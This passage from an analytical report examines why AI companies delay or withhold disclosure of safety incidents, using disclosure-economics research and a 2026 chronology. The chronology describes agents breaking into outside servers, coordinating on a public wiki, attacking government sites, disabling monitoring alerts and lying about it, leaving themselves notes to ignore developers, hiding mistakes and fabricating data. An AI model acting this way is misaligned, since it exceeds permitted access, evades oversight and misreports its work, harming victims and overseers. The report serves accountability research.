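Verrecchia (1983) instead assumed that everyone knows the company has evidence, but that publishing it has a cost, *c*. Companies that score below a threshold, *t*, stay silent, so on the same scale their average score is *t*/2. A company at the threshold does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so *t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*. If the cost is a tenth of the scale, companies withhold the worst fifth of results, and if it is half the scale or more, they publish nothing.

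Every silent company in Verrecchia's model is withholding evidence, whereas some in Dye's have none, so the right remedy depends on why companies are silent. If AI companies are silent because disclosure is costly, proof that they read their logs will not change much, but lowering the cost might. Verrecchia also assumes that disclosure costs the same whatever the result. Disclosing a serious AI incident probably costs more than disclosing a minor one, because it is more likely to lead to a lawsuit, and this gives companies another reason to hide their worst results.

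Contrary to the objection from unravelling, these models show that the second premise can be true even if outsiders are intelligent and suspicious, though they do not show that AI companies withhold incidents.

### Outsiders who might find out

The third premise is that few outsiders can find or publish the facts. Victims, researchers, journalists and former employees sometimes do, though they may depend on the company to tell them first, as the Philadelphia police did.

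*Customer Concentration and Public Disclosure* (Crawford, Huang and colleagues, 2019) argues that large customers can learn about a supplier privately and so have less need of public information. A supplier that depends on a few such customers therefore faces less demand for disclosure. The same could happen in AI. Large corporate customers have the most power to demand that an incident be made public, but they may get private briefings and so need publication least. Small customers may have to wait for the public account.

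Insurers could become another independent source of incident information, because policyholders have to tell them about a loss to claim for it. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers pool incident data and that governments require companies to disclose severe incidents. Trout works for a company that specialises in AI insurance, so he has a commercial interest in the proposal. According to their report, most of the AI agent risk that insurers carry is in older policies that don't mention it and weren't priced for it, so insurers can't yet provide much of a check.

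### Founders, families and votes

A founder with most of the votes can enforce a good deal of silence about safety incidents, but may have less reason than a hired manager to want it, which is a difficulty for the fourth premise. A founder whose wealth is mostly in the company loses heavily if a hidden failure later comes out, whereas a hired manager may have left by then.

Chen, Chen and Cheng (2008), in *Do family firms provide more or less voluntary disclosure?*, compared voluntary disclosure by family and non-family firms in the S&P 1500, an index of American companies. They counted a company as a family firm if its founders or members of their families were still top executives, directors or large shareholders, so Meta and Alphabet would qualify today. They examined 4,415 company-years from 1996 to 2000 and adjusted for differences in size, performance and other characteristics.

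Family firms were 8.1 percentage points less likely than other firms to publish earnings forecasts. The gap was 9.0 points for good news and 5.4 for bad. But they were more likely to warn of bad results after a financial period had ended and before they announced their earnings. The reported coefficient implies that their odds of doing so were about 36% higher. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because founding families worry more about lawsuits and damage to their reputation.

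*Corporate disclosures by family firms*, an earlier working paper by Ali, Chen and Radhakrishnan (2005), found a similar contrast among S&P 500 companies. The worse the news, the more likely companies were to issue a forecast, and this effect was stronger in family firms. Yet family firms volunteered less information about their governance, including how they chose directors and supervised management.

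These results are the best evidence against the fourth premise, but they may not apply to AI incidents. Poor earnings become public within weeks even if the company gives no warning, whereas many AI incidents would never come out if the company said nothing. Families may quickly disclose bad news they cannot hide but keep quiet about news they can, and their reticence about governance is consistent with this. The results are also old, and before Regulation FD took effect in October 2000, companies could brief favoured analysts privately. A family firm that published fewer forecasts may have been sharing them that way.

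Founders whose votes far exceed their equity have less to lose from secrecy. If concealing an incident eventually cost Meta's shareholders $1 billion, Zuckerberg would lose about $130 million because he owns 13% of the equity. Other investors would lose $870 million but could not outvote him.

In most studies of companies with unequal voting rights, it is hard to separate cause from effect, because founders choose this share structure and those who choose it may already be unusually secretive. Muravyev and Telyatnikov (2024), in *The Wedge between Ownership and Control, Shareholder Identity and Corporate Disclosure*, avoided much of this problem by studying Russia. During the privatisations of the early 1990s, staff at companies with expensive plant and equipment often could not afford a majority of the shares, so they chose a scheme that gave them free non-voting shares instead. These companies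 therefore had two classes of shares for reasons that had little to do with secrecy.

One study covered 125 Russian companies from 2002 to 2010, with 559 observations, and measured disclosure with an index of more than 90 items. Companies with two share classes disclosed about 9% less than companies with one. Disclosure fell as the largest shareholder's voting rights rose, and it rose with that shareholder's share of the equity. The effect was strongest when the largest shareholder was a private Russian individual or company, and almost absent when it was a foreign investor from outside the offshore tax havens.

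This is the most direct support for the fourth premise because it separates votes from equity, but it has weaknesses. The need for expensive equipment could itself affect how much a company discloses, and the largest shareholders were not assigned at random. The index also combines legally required disclosures with voluntary ones. Russian companies in the 2000s operated under weaker legal protections for investors than American companies do now, so the 9% figure is a poor guide to the size of any effect at Meta or SpaceX.

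American evidence on companies with two share classes is mixed. Tinaikar (2014), in *Voluntary disclosure and ownership structure*, found that they disclosed less about executive pay, which he attributed to managers hiding excessive pay. But Muravyev and Telyatnikov review American studies in which these companies' accounts predicted future earnings better than other companies' accounts did. Both findings could be true, because controllers may publish reliable accounts and still hide what embarrasses them personally. They would probably be more inclined to hide an AI incident that resulted from their own decision, such as skipping a safety review to release a model sooner.

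### Concentrated industries

Other researchers have studied industry concentration, the extent to which a few companies dominate an industry, regardless of who owns them. In *Industry concentration and corporate disclosure policy*, Ali, Klasa and Yeung (2014) compared US Census data on concentration with how often companies forecast their earnings and how far ahead, how analysts rated their openness, and how accurately analysts could predict their results.

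Companies in more concentrated industries made fewer forecasts, and their forecasts covered shorter periods. Analysts rated these companies as less open and found their earnings harder to predict. When they needed money, they tended to sell shares privately, which requires much less disclosure than selling them to the public. Ali, Klasa and Yeung think these companies probably disclose less because information is more useful to competitors in such industries.

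Lang and Sul (2014), in *Linking industry concentration to proprietary costs and disclosure*, responded that the wider evidence was mixed. They pointed out that theory makes no strong prediction about the effect of concentration, and that researchers struggle to measure it. It is also hard to tell which disclosures would help a competitor.

Many studies calculate concentration from databases of listed companies because the data are easy to get. *The Limitations of Industry Concentration Measures Constructed with Compustat Data* (Ali, Klasa and Yeung, 2009) found that such measures had a correlation of only 0.13 with Census figures, which include private companies. The Federal Reserve (2023) later calculated correlations of 0.12 to 0.15 for the share of sales held by the four largest companies, and a slightly negative correlation for an index that gives more weight to the largest companies.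 The 2014 study avoids this problem by using Census data. Repeating it for AI with data on listed companies would leave out private companies such as OpenAI.

*Product market competition and firms' narrative disclosures* (2016) reports that companies in concentrated industries did not publish less about their risks, but avoided revealing much by writing descriptions that resembled their competitors'. If AI companies did the same, the length of their safety reports would show little about how open they were.

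None of these studies measured AI incidents, so they give no estimate of how many remain hidden. They show that market structure and disclosure are related, and that the relation can depend on the kind of information. An earnings forecast is useful to investors and may help competitors, but it does not usually expose the company to a lawsuit from a third party, as a report that its AI broke into someone's computer might.

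### The same investors behind competing companies

Evidence suggests that common ownership, in which the same investors hold stakes in competing companies, increases disclosure, even though other kinds of concentration might be expected to reduce it. Park, Sani and colleagues (2019) argued in *Disclosure incentives when competing firms have common ownership* that a company has less reason to hide information from a competitor if the same investor owns part of both. The investor also benefits when one company's disclosure helps the other to raise money.

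Researchers studied 54,541 observations of American listed companies from 1999 to 2015. They counted a company as commonly owned if one investor held more than 5% of it and more than 5% of another company in the industry. In their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2019), they report that common ownership increased the disclosure of earnings forecasts by 8.8% and of planned capital spending by 12.9%. Common ownership generally made no difference to how much companies blacked out in the contracts they had to publish.

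Investors might prefer companies that already disclose a lot. To test this, the researchers looked at mergers between financial institutions, which can give two companies a common owner for reasons unrelated to their disclosures. The results suggested that common ownership increases disclosure. In another test, described in an MIT Sloan article, companies disclosed more after a competitor with the same owner lost a source of public information.

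In *Facilitating Tacit Collusion*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Pawliczek, Skinner and Zechman argue instead that commonly owned companies use public statements to coordinate with each other and keep prices high without an illegal private agreement. They found that the link between common ownership and disclosure was weaker where collusion would be harder, such as in industries with many companies or unpredictable demand. It was also weaker when the companies shared directors, who could give them another way to communicate.

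On either explanation, common ownership encourages companies to publish information that benefits the other companies their investors own, but disclosing an incident may not benefit them. News that one company's agent broke into a server could make customers and regulators suspicious of every AI company, so an investor in several of them might prefer silence. But the news could also help the other companies prevent a similar incident. The 8.8% and 12.9% figures therefore don't show whether common owners would favour disclosing AI incidents.

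### Rivalry as the cause of silence

A rival explanation is that AI companies don't disclose incidents mainly because they compete so hard, rather than because there are so few of them. A developer that reports an incident may lose customers to one that does not. Kolt and colleagues say that developers may be unwilling to report without an assurance that their competitors will too.

This explanation is compatible with the results for concentrated industries, because an industry with few companies can still be fiercely competitive, as frontier AI is. One firm's secrets may make little difference to any particular competitor in an industry with hundreds of small companies, but when there are only five, each can study the others closely and respond to what it learns. Ali, Klasa and Yeung also suggest a reason related to competitors for low disclosure in concentrated industries.

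Industry statistics may therefore be a poor measure of how much competition managers feel. Dedman and Lennox (2009), in *Perceived competition, profitability and the withholding of information about sales and the cost of sales*, studied managers' own perceptions of competition, including the threat from new competitors and how readily customers would react to a price change. They also examined whether industry concentration was related to those perceptions.

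Competition can also encourage disclosure, depending on what companies compete for. *Multidimensional Competition and Corporate Disclosure* (2016) proposes that competition faced by a particular firm makes disclosure more costly, while industry-wide competition gives firms reasons to disclose. *Management Forecasts in Crowded Sectors* reports that companies gave more guidance when they had to compete harder for investors' attention. AI companies compete for investors, staff and business customers, some of whom may value candour about safety. But a company can also attract investors by publishing good news without mentioning incidents.

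Companies sometimes use competition as an excuse for withholding information. American companies can obtain exemptions from some disclosure rules by claiming that publication would harm them competitively. Akamah, in *Strategic Non-disclosure of Major Customer Identity*, points out that the claim may be true or may hide unfavourable news. She cites an investor who accused Yongye International of hiding such news when it refused to name its major customers. An AI company that withholds the details of an incident to protect trade secrets can face the same doubt, which outsiders usually cannot resolve without seeing those details.

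OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 could have encouraged Anthropic to publish its own incidents, because Anthropic no longer had to fear being the only company to admit a problem. The disclosure also gave outsiders a reason to think that other developers' logs contained similar events, which makes silence more suspicious in Dye's model.

The choice of policy depends on whether competition or control causes the silence. If companies keep quiet because they fear losing ground to competitors, a reporting duty that applies to all of them removes much of the disadvantage. If a controlling owner wants to hide a personal mistake, requiring competitors to report theirs does not remove that motive, so the duty will work only if someone can check compliance.

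### A few large companies may be easier to supervise

Concentration could also make incidents easier to uncover. A regulator can inspect five frontier developers much more easily than five hundred. Large companies can afford to keep detailed logs and employ people to read them. When three providers supply most deployments, one provider's report could warn a large share of users about a fault.

Cooperation may also be easier in a small group. Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers that contribute safety information should receive it from others. With five members, everyone would soon notice if one contributed nothing, whereas one company among hundreds could go unnoticed.

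But a regulator that supervises five companies also depends on them for most of what it knows. If one company gives a misleading account, the regulator has few others with comparable systems to check it against. The regulator needs technical staff who can question what the companies tell it, and Kolt and colleagues warn that governments will need considerable time and talent to build that ability.

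Supervised companies also report first to an authority, which may keep the reports confidential. A regulator could know about every serious incident at five companies without the public learning of any. That would be better than nobody outside the companies knowing, but it would not refute the argument's conclusion, which is about public disclosure.

Concentration makes anonymity, a common way of encouraging candid reports, less effective. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing developers' names from some of the information they share with competitors and independent experts, so that a company can describe a failure without damaging its reputation. They acknowledge that readers may be able to identify the company from the details. This is easier when only a few companies could have trained the model, because readers have fewer to rule out.

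## The agent incidents of 2026: who found them and who told the public

Studies of earnings forecasts are only indirect evidence of how AI companies handle their incidents. More direct evidence emerged between July and October 2026, when the public learned of a series of incidents in which AI agents had reached external computer systems during training or tests. For several of them, enough dates are public to work out when the company found the incident and how long it then took to publish it.

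### Hugging Face announces a break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from accounts by both companies and outside investigators. It began on 12 May, when an agent in training left a note for other agents in a software store inside OpenAI. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet. An OpenAI team noticed problematic behaviour in late May, but the company did not respond adequately. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI's repair erased their messages. The agents started again on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's servers on 10–12 July.

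Hugging Face's security software detected signs of the attack but did not alert the staff on call. The company announced the intrusion on 16 July and said that it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI connected its own agents to the intrusion on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), a blog post mainly about a later case, the software developer Simon Willison dates OpenAI's discovery to 19 July.

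OpenAI detected the break-in nine or ten days after it began and disclosed it one or two days later. By then Hugging Face had been publicly looking for the culprit for several days. Because the break-in was already public, OpenAI could have hidden only its own part in it. Its quick disclosure is therefore weak evidence of what it would have done if Hugging Face had noticed nothing.

Hugging Face would have struggled to identify the source of the intrusion alone. OpenAI said the main model involved was a research model it used only internally, so outsiders had no public product to compare it with.

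The ten-day figure also leaves out the warning in late May. OpenAI discussed that failure in its technical report, published in late August alongside a study by the research groups METR (2026) and Redwood Research. OpenAI could redact the study's text. Some of OpenAI's staff therefore knew that agents were misbehaving almost two months before the company publicly linked its agents to the break-in. As with the GPT-4 test in India, it is unclear how far up the company this knowledge went. Lemieux and Abouzeid's chronology gives no date for when OpenAI's board or its foundation's safety committee heard about the warning.

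OpenAI was already willing to publish some failures. On 20 July, the day it traced the break-in to its own agents, it released *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which described how a model built for long tasks had failed in new ways during limited internal use and how the company had paused access to it.

### Anthropic searches its old tests

Anthropic's review of 141,000 past test runs, which followed OpenAI's disclosure, is the clearest example of a developer volunteering an incident. The models had been doing cybersecurity exercises built by a contractor. According to their instructions, they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that a single copy of a model worked for 10 to 34 hours in each incident. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems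 installed, and then entered a real security company's database.

The incidents dated back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic began looking after 21 July and published on 30 July, so it took about three to four months to detect the earliest incident and then at most nine days to disclose it. No victim had publicly linked an intrusion to Claude by then. Anthropic could have kept quiet for longer, although OpenAI's admission had given people a reason to ask about such incidents.

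A later review found a fourth incident that Anthropic's first scan had missed, and the company included it in an assessment on 9 September. The first scan had therefore missed at least one in four of the incidents of this kind in Anthropic's own records, even though its staff knew what they were looking for.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it attributed them more to faulty test arrangements than to the models' alignment, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that Anthropic's account of what the models did stayed the same while its explanation of why changed. A developer can therefore publish the facts of an incident quickly and revise its explanation of the cause later, as Anthropic did.

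Anthropic then extended its search beyond cybersecurity exercises to other tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. It looked first for incidents as severe as the July ones, found none, and moved on to milder cases. These included the Philadelphia murder tip and 20 applications for US visas that a model had submitted through a State Department website. A State Department official said the model submitted 19 in August 2025 and one in May 2026, according to the PJ Media commentary article *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). All were incomplete, and the department processed none.

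According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, the White House said that Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September and contacted the Super Intelligence Force on Friday 9 October. PJ Media reports that Anthropic contacted officials on the Thursday. Both could be right if the company approached the State Department first. Anthropic volunteered the type of incident in its public report of 9 October but did not name the department, which the press later identified. The New York Times was the first to report the visa forms.

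### The German wiki

The third route to publication was through outsiders who looked for incidents themselves. After the Hugging Face breach, a small group of researchers searched the internet for other stray agents. In late August they found traces of thousands of them on DSEWiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) names the researchers as Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, who rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. Published counts of the agents' posts range from 15,000 to 18,000.

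Willison's summary of their timeline begins with test edits on a related site on 11 May. Agents started posting lists of links to DSEWiki on 24 May, and a human moderator deleted them as spam on 2 June. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, mostly to share answers to a timed research test. They stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst on 1–2 July. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut them down in June. If he is right, someone at the company may have known about the wiki more than two months before the public did. But the agents could also have stopped because their test ended.

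The moderator had noticed the activity within nine days but did not know what it was. The researchers had to rely on circumstantial evidence to attribute it to OpenAI. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI often uses. Many other companies also use Azure, and the stronger evidence came from public server logs. These showed that OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the wiki after the agents took it over, according to Gizmodo's *Another Rogue OpenAI Agent Swarm Went Undisclosed*. The researchers acknowledged gaps in their account because they had only the posts, while OpenAI had the agents' reasoning, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*.

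Reuters published the findings on 4 September. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that attempts to investigate more widely had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false, but did not say in its denial whether officials had known about the wiki. It also complained that Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it the findings before publication.

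A day later OpenAI confirmed the incident and acknowledged not disclosing it. The company said it had treated the wiki as a case of misalignment (a model behaving in ways its developers did not intend) similar to others it had already shared, whereas the Hugging Face break-in had required a conventional security response. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts this distinction, since the break-in had security consequences for another company and the wiki looked to OpenAI like a research finding.

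That explanation implies that OpenAI must have known about the wiki already, since it had classed it as one more case of misalignment. Failure to detect the incident therefore does not explain the last weeks of OpenAI's silence. OpenAI's motive is less certain. Willison thinks a cover-up would have made no sense because the evidence was on public websites, but OpenAI's staff might reasonably have expected nobody to find it. The pages were on a dormant wiki, a moderator had deleted many of them, and the posts did not prove who ran the agents.

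After the researchers published their data, volunteers found more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes a group that had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites but had not linked most of them to any company. One was a wiki that a high-school teacher had built for a chemistry class. Agents made close to 30 edits to it between May and July, according to Fortune (2026). At that point OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. Larsen told Axios that the company should have disclosed it immediately.

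### Transluce and the government websites

Transluce, an AI research lab, found evidence in the records of two public web services that agents had used to fetch pages. Its first analysis, published on 23 September, described three failed attempts to break into providers of public data, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, between 25 May and 21 June. Transluce linked two of the attempts to the agents behind the wiki because the targets, tactics and timing matched, and it traced the same pattern of behaviour back to 6 March.

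A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported two more failed attempts. In one, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on 17 June, apparently to answer a question about school counsellors and race-related bullying. In the other, 13 of 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada carried an attack. Agents also put aggressive but less severe pressure on sites run by the White House, five other federal bodies and five states. Cable and colleagues found no case in which agents obtained non-public information.

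Cable and colleagues matched the Education Department requests to a question in a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, that Google had published. The match suggests what the agents were trying to do but not who was running them, because any developer can use a public benchmark. More than 10,000 of the requests also contained a tag beginning with "oai", which suggests a link to OpenAI but does not prove one. Cable and colleagues did not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, although the tactics resembled those of agents they had linked to the company.

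The New York Times reported the American findings on 25 September. OpenAI confirmed that an agent had retrieved public Census Bureau data with a login that wasn't its own, and that agents had posted public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on another website. It was still investigating the attempt on the Education Department. The company said that none of this amounted to a breach and that it had notified the agencies in recent weeks, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. Here too, OpenAI had known of at least some incidents and had told the agencies before the press reported them to the public.

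Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had not been as fast as it would have liked. CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* quotes him as saying that the company was trying to balance transparency against "gaining a clear understanding". This is a fair reason to delay explaining an incident but a weaker one to delay announcing it, since Anthropic published its July incidents within nine days and corrected its explanation afterwards.

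In June an OpenAI agent entered a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health-insurance scheme, without permission. This separate incident was more serious than the failed attempt on the health institute. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed it in September. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* reports that OpenAI told the Australian authorities on 10 September and said it had found no sign of access to patient records. TechRadar reported that 84 days passed between the breach and the notification, which dates the breach to 18 June. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNN that the company learned of an Australian incident in August, though CNN's wording leaves some doubt about whether this was the incident at the Medicare portal or the one at the health institute.

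### OpenAI's disclosure process

On 16 September, eleven days after promising it, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it tracks, investigates and discloses misalignment. The process starts with its own staff, as Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported. Any employee can flag a suspected incident. The safety and alignment teams review it and place it on one of three tracks, which Asianet Newsable lists with their targets:

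- OpenAI aims to publish an incident that is "ready for disclosure" within six business days.
- It aims to publish one that needs a "minor investigation" within 12 business days.
- A "larger investigation" can take longer, particularly if the incident involves third parties.

The scope includes unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, at any stage from development to public use. According to Hürriyet Daily News, an incident does not have to cause harm or belong to a wider pattern to qualify. The wiki would therefore have qualified.

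OpenAI's framework is voluntary, and the company's own teams decide whether a flagged event qualifies and which track it goes on. An employee who flags an event cannot make the company publish it. The track without a fixed publication target is the one most likely to contain incidents like those at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, where outsiders have the greatest interest in a prompt warning. The exemption can be justified, since a victim may need time to repair its systems or may ask for privacy. In those cases, the company's notice to the victim matters more than the publication date, but the tracks set no target for notifying victims.

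OpenAI published six accounts of particular cases along with the framework:

- A model related to GPT-6 Astra wrote instructions to itself in 27 summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore the developer's messages.
- Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol in training left themselves instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data, and often followed them.
- A model looking for earnings figures used a leaked access key, failed to get the data and made the figures up.
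- Another model uploaded a file of its own to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source.
- Agents used the internal software store as a message board, as they did before the Hugging Face breach.
- Agents working together shared a file through a public hosting service, although their instructions told them to use only local files.

Lemieux and Abouzeid note that a monitor covering only 20% of samples caught GPT-5.6 Sol's concealment six weeks after it began. The search for earnings figures took place on 15 May, 124 days before publication. Asianet Newsable dates the earliest of the six cases to October, while OpenAI said it had observed them all in the previous six months. If both are right, OpenAI took more than four months to notice the earliest case.

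The six cases OpenAI published on 16 September did not include the Australian incident, although the company had told the Australian government about it by 10 September. OpenAI had known about it since August, if CNN's date refers to the Medicare portal. The public heard about it from Albanese. This was selective disclosure, though OpenAI may have been following its own framework, under which an incident involving a foreign government could wait for a larger investigation.

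The first incidents that can be dated and checked against the targets happened in October. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off alerts from a system that monitors OpenAI's agents for misbehaviour. On 6 October, another agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, removed monitoring from a program it was moving and then told the user it had not. OpenAI detected each incident the same day and published both on 20 October, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026).

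Publication came 12 business days after the first incident and 10 after the second, or 11 and nine excluding the federal holiday on 12 October. OpenAI therefore met its target if it had put the incidents on the "minor investigation" track, but missed it if they were "ready for disclosure". This assumes that the target period starts at detection. If it starts when the teams finish sorting a case, OpenAI had more time.

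These cases were easy to publish because both arose in internal coding work and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, neither led to a hack of anyone else's website or service. OpenAI also published them before it could explain them. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation". OpenAI's post also mentioned several earlier cases in which staff or agents had started running software with monitoring disabled. If OpenAI knew of those cases before September, it had kept them out of its first six accounts.

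### The incidents compared

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government tester, also had an incident. It ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* dates the activity to 25–28 July and the institute's discovery of it to 28 July. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and notified GitHub, the website where the agents had been active, before publishing. It probably published in early August. Its account refers to Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July, and a bulletin from the security news outlet Risky Business discusses the incident and quotes a post of 6 August.

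Much less is known about the incidents at Meta and Google. CNN lists both among the companies that have reported agents going astray. The Risky Business bulletin covered Meta's incident and quoted a post in which Willison joked that Google still needed to catch up. Google's incident therefore probably became public between that post and CNN's article in late September. Neither CNN nor the bulletin dates the events or their discovery, so it is impossible to tell how long either company took to disclose its incident.

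Dates in the table are in 2026 unless another year is shown, and a dash means that the accounts cited above do not establish the date.

| Incident | Date of event | Who detected it | When the company knew | When victims or governments heard | Who published first | Detection lag | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 10–12 July | Hugging Face | 19 or 20 July (disputed); some staff saw warning signs in late May | Hugging Face found the intrusion itself | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI followed on 21 July | 9–10 days | 1–2 days |
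| Anthropic models enter outside systems during tests | From April | Anthropic | Between 21 and 30 July for the first three | – | Anthropic, 30 July; a fourth case on 9 September | About 3–4 months for the earliest | 9 days at most for the first three |
| Agents act against real people in AISI's 122 runs | 25–28 July | AISI | 28 July (AISI) | GitHub heard before publication | AISI, probably early August | 3 days at most | Probably under two weeks |
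| Meta's and Google's incidents | – | – | – | – | Apparently the companies; Meta by August, Google by late September | – | – |
| OpenAI agent enters the Australian Medicare portal | June (18 June by TechRadar's count) | OpenAI | August (CNN's wording is unclear) | 10 September | Australia's prime minister, September | 44–74 days | Between about 3 and 8 weeks |
| Agents take over the German wiki | 24 May to 2 July | A moderator, who took it for spam; researchers in late August | Weeks before 4 September, according to Reuters' sources | – | Researchers and Reuters, 4 September | – | Several weeks |
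| OpenAI agents misuse Census Bureau and SEC data | Summer | OpenAI | Some weeks before 25 September | Some weeks before 25 September | The New York Times, 25 September | – | Some weeks |
| Agents try to break into a US Education Department site | 17 June | Transluce | OpenAI was still investigating on 25 September | 25 September, from Transluce | The New York Times, 25 September | – | – |
| Anthropic model submits 20 visa forms | August 2025 (19 forms) and May (one) | Anthropic | Late September | 8 or 9 October (accounts differ) | The New York Times; Anthropic's report of 9 October left out the agency's name | About 13 months, and 4–5 months | About 1–3 weeks |
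| OpenAI agents weaken internal monitoring | 3 and 6 October | OpenAI | The same days | No outside victim known | OpenAI, 20 October | Under a day | 17 and 14 days |

### Late detection and withholding

When the delays before detection and before disclosure are both known, late detection usually accounts for most of the time before the public learned of an incident. If Anthropic found the visa forms on 28 September, when it found the Philadelphia tip, late detection explains at least 97% of the delay in disclosing the August 2025 forms. A law requiring publication within a day of discovery would then have made them public about ten days earlier, still more than a year after the incident. Searching the logs earlier could have eliminated most of that delay.

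In Australia, OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to detect the breach and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. A notification deadline could have shortened only the second period. The German wiki incident is the best-supported case of withholding, because OpenAI acknowledged that it didn't disclose the incident and its explanation implies that it knew. The incidents at the Census Bureau and the SEC were also withheld from the public, though the agencies knew about them. Whether any rule required OpenAI to report these incidents is a separate legal question.

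Notifying a victim can lead to disclosure even when the company plans to say nothing in public. The Philadelphia police issued a press release two days after hearing from Anthropic, and Albanese spoke publicly within about two weeks of OpenAI's notice. The wiki made no such disclosure. Its moderator had deleted the posts without knowing that an AI company was involved.

In every listed case where OpenAI's agents reached an identified outside organisation, somebody else published first, whereas OpenAI was first to publish the incidents inside its own systems. This pattern would arise even if OpenAI disclosed both kinds of incident equally readily, because nobody outside the company could have published the internal ones. Any internal incident that OpenAI withheld would be missing from the table.

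The better comparison is with Anthropic, which in July was the first to disclose its models' breaches of outside organisations. Those organisations could have gone to the press, as Hugging Face did, but none seems to have done so before Anthropic published. Anthropic's disclosure in October was more like OpenAI's, because the police and The New York Times supplied details that Anthropic's report left out.

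### Why the companies that search look worse

Anthropic's published total rose each time it searched further. It reported three breaches in July, a fourth in September, and a set of milder cases in October, some more than a year old. Much of the increase came from reading old logs. A company that stopped after its first scan would have looked safer because it would have reported one fewer breach and none of the milder cases. OpenAI similarly says that its own accounts do not show how often its models misbehave.

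Lemieux and Abouzeid analyzed only incidents for which they could consult a primary source. None of their 18 cases involves an agent from Meta or Google reaching a real outside system. These companies may have run fewer agents with internet access, searched fewer logs or published less detail, but we cannot tell which from the number of known incidents.

AISI's exercise offers a fairer comparison because the same tester gave different companies' models the same task and reviewed every run. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI chose which runs to count. Nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 contained unauthorised actions (21%), compared with one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of the 44 with five other models. However, the rates come from a single exercise with some faulty instructions, and the runs were not fully independent because some agents found and used what earlier ones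 had left behind. AISI had also turned off safety filters that the public versions have.

### Lags and ownership

The table contains too few independent cases to show whether ownership affects disclosure. Only two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have incidents with dates for both lags. Among the companies that answer to their founders or controlling shareholders, Meta's and Google's incidents lack dates, and xAI has no incidents in the table.

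| Type of control | Developers with dated incidents | Detection lag | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | One (OpenAI) | Under a day to 74 days | 1 day to about 8 weeks |
| Trust and founders | One (Anthropic) | About 10 weeks to 13 months | About 1–3 weeks |
| Founders or a controlling shareholder | None (Meta, Google and xAI) | – | – |
| Government body, for comparison | One tester (AISI) | 3 days at most | Probably under two weeks |

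Adding more incidents from the same companies would not solve the problem, because each company is closer to a single case than to three or four. Anthropic's incidents all came out of one continuing review, and several of OpenAI's involved related agents in the same few months. Anthropic's longer detection lags may also reflect how far back it searched, since a company can report a 13-month lag only if it reads logs that old.

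OpenAI's disclosure lag ranged from a day or two to several weeks while its ownership stayed the same, so ownership cannot explain that difference. The company was fastest when the victim had already gone public. It took two to three weeks to disclose internal incidents once it had set itself a target, and it was slowest to disclose the wiki and Medicare portal incidents, when it had no published target and initially faced no public questions. This is consistent with outside pressure speeding up disclosure, although the incidents also differed in severity and in how long they took to investigate.

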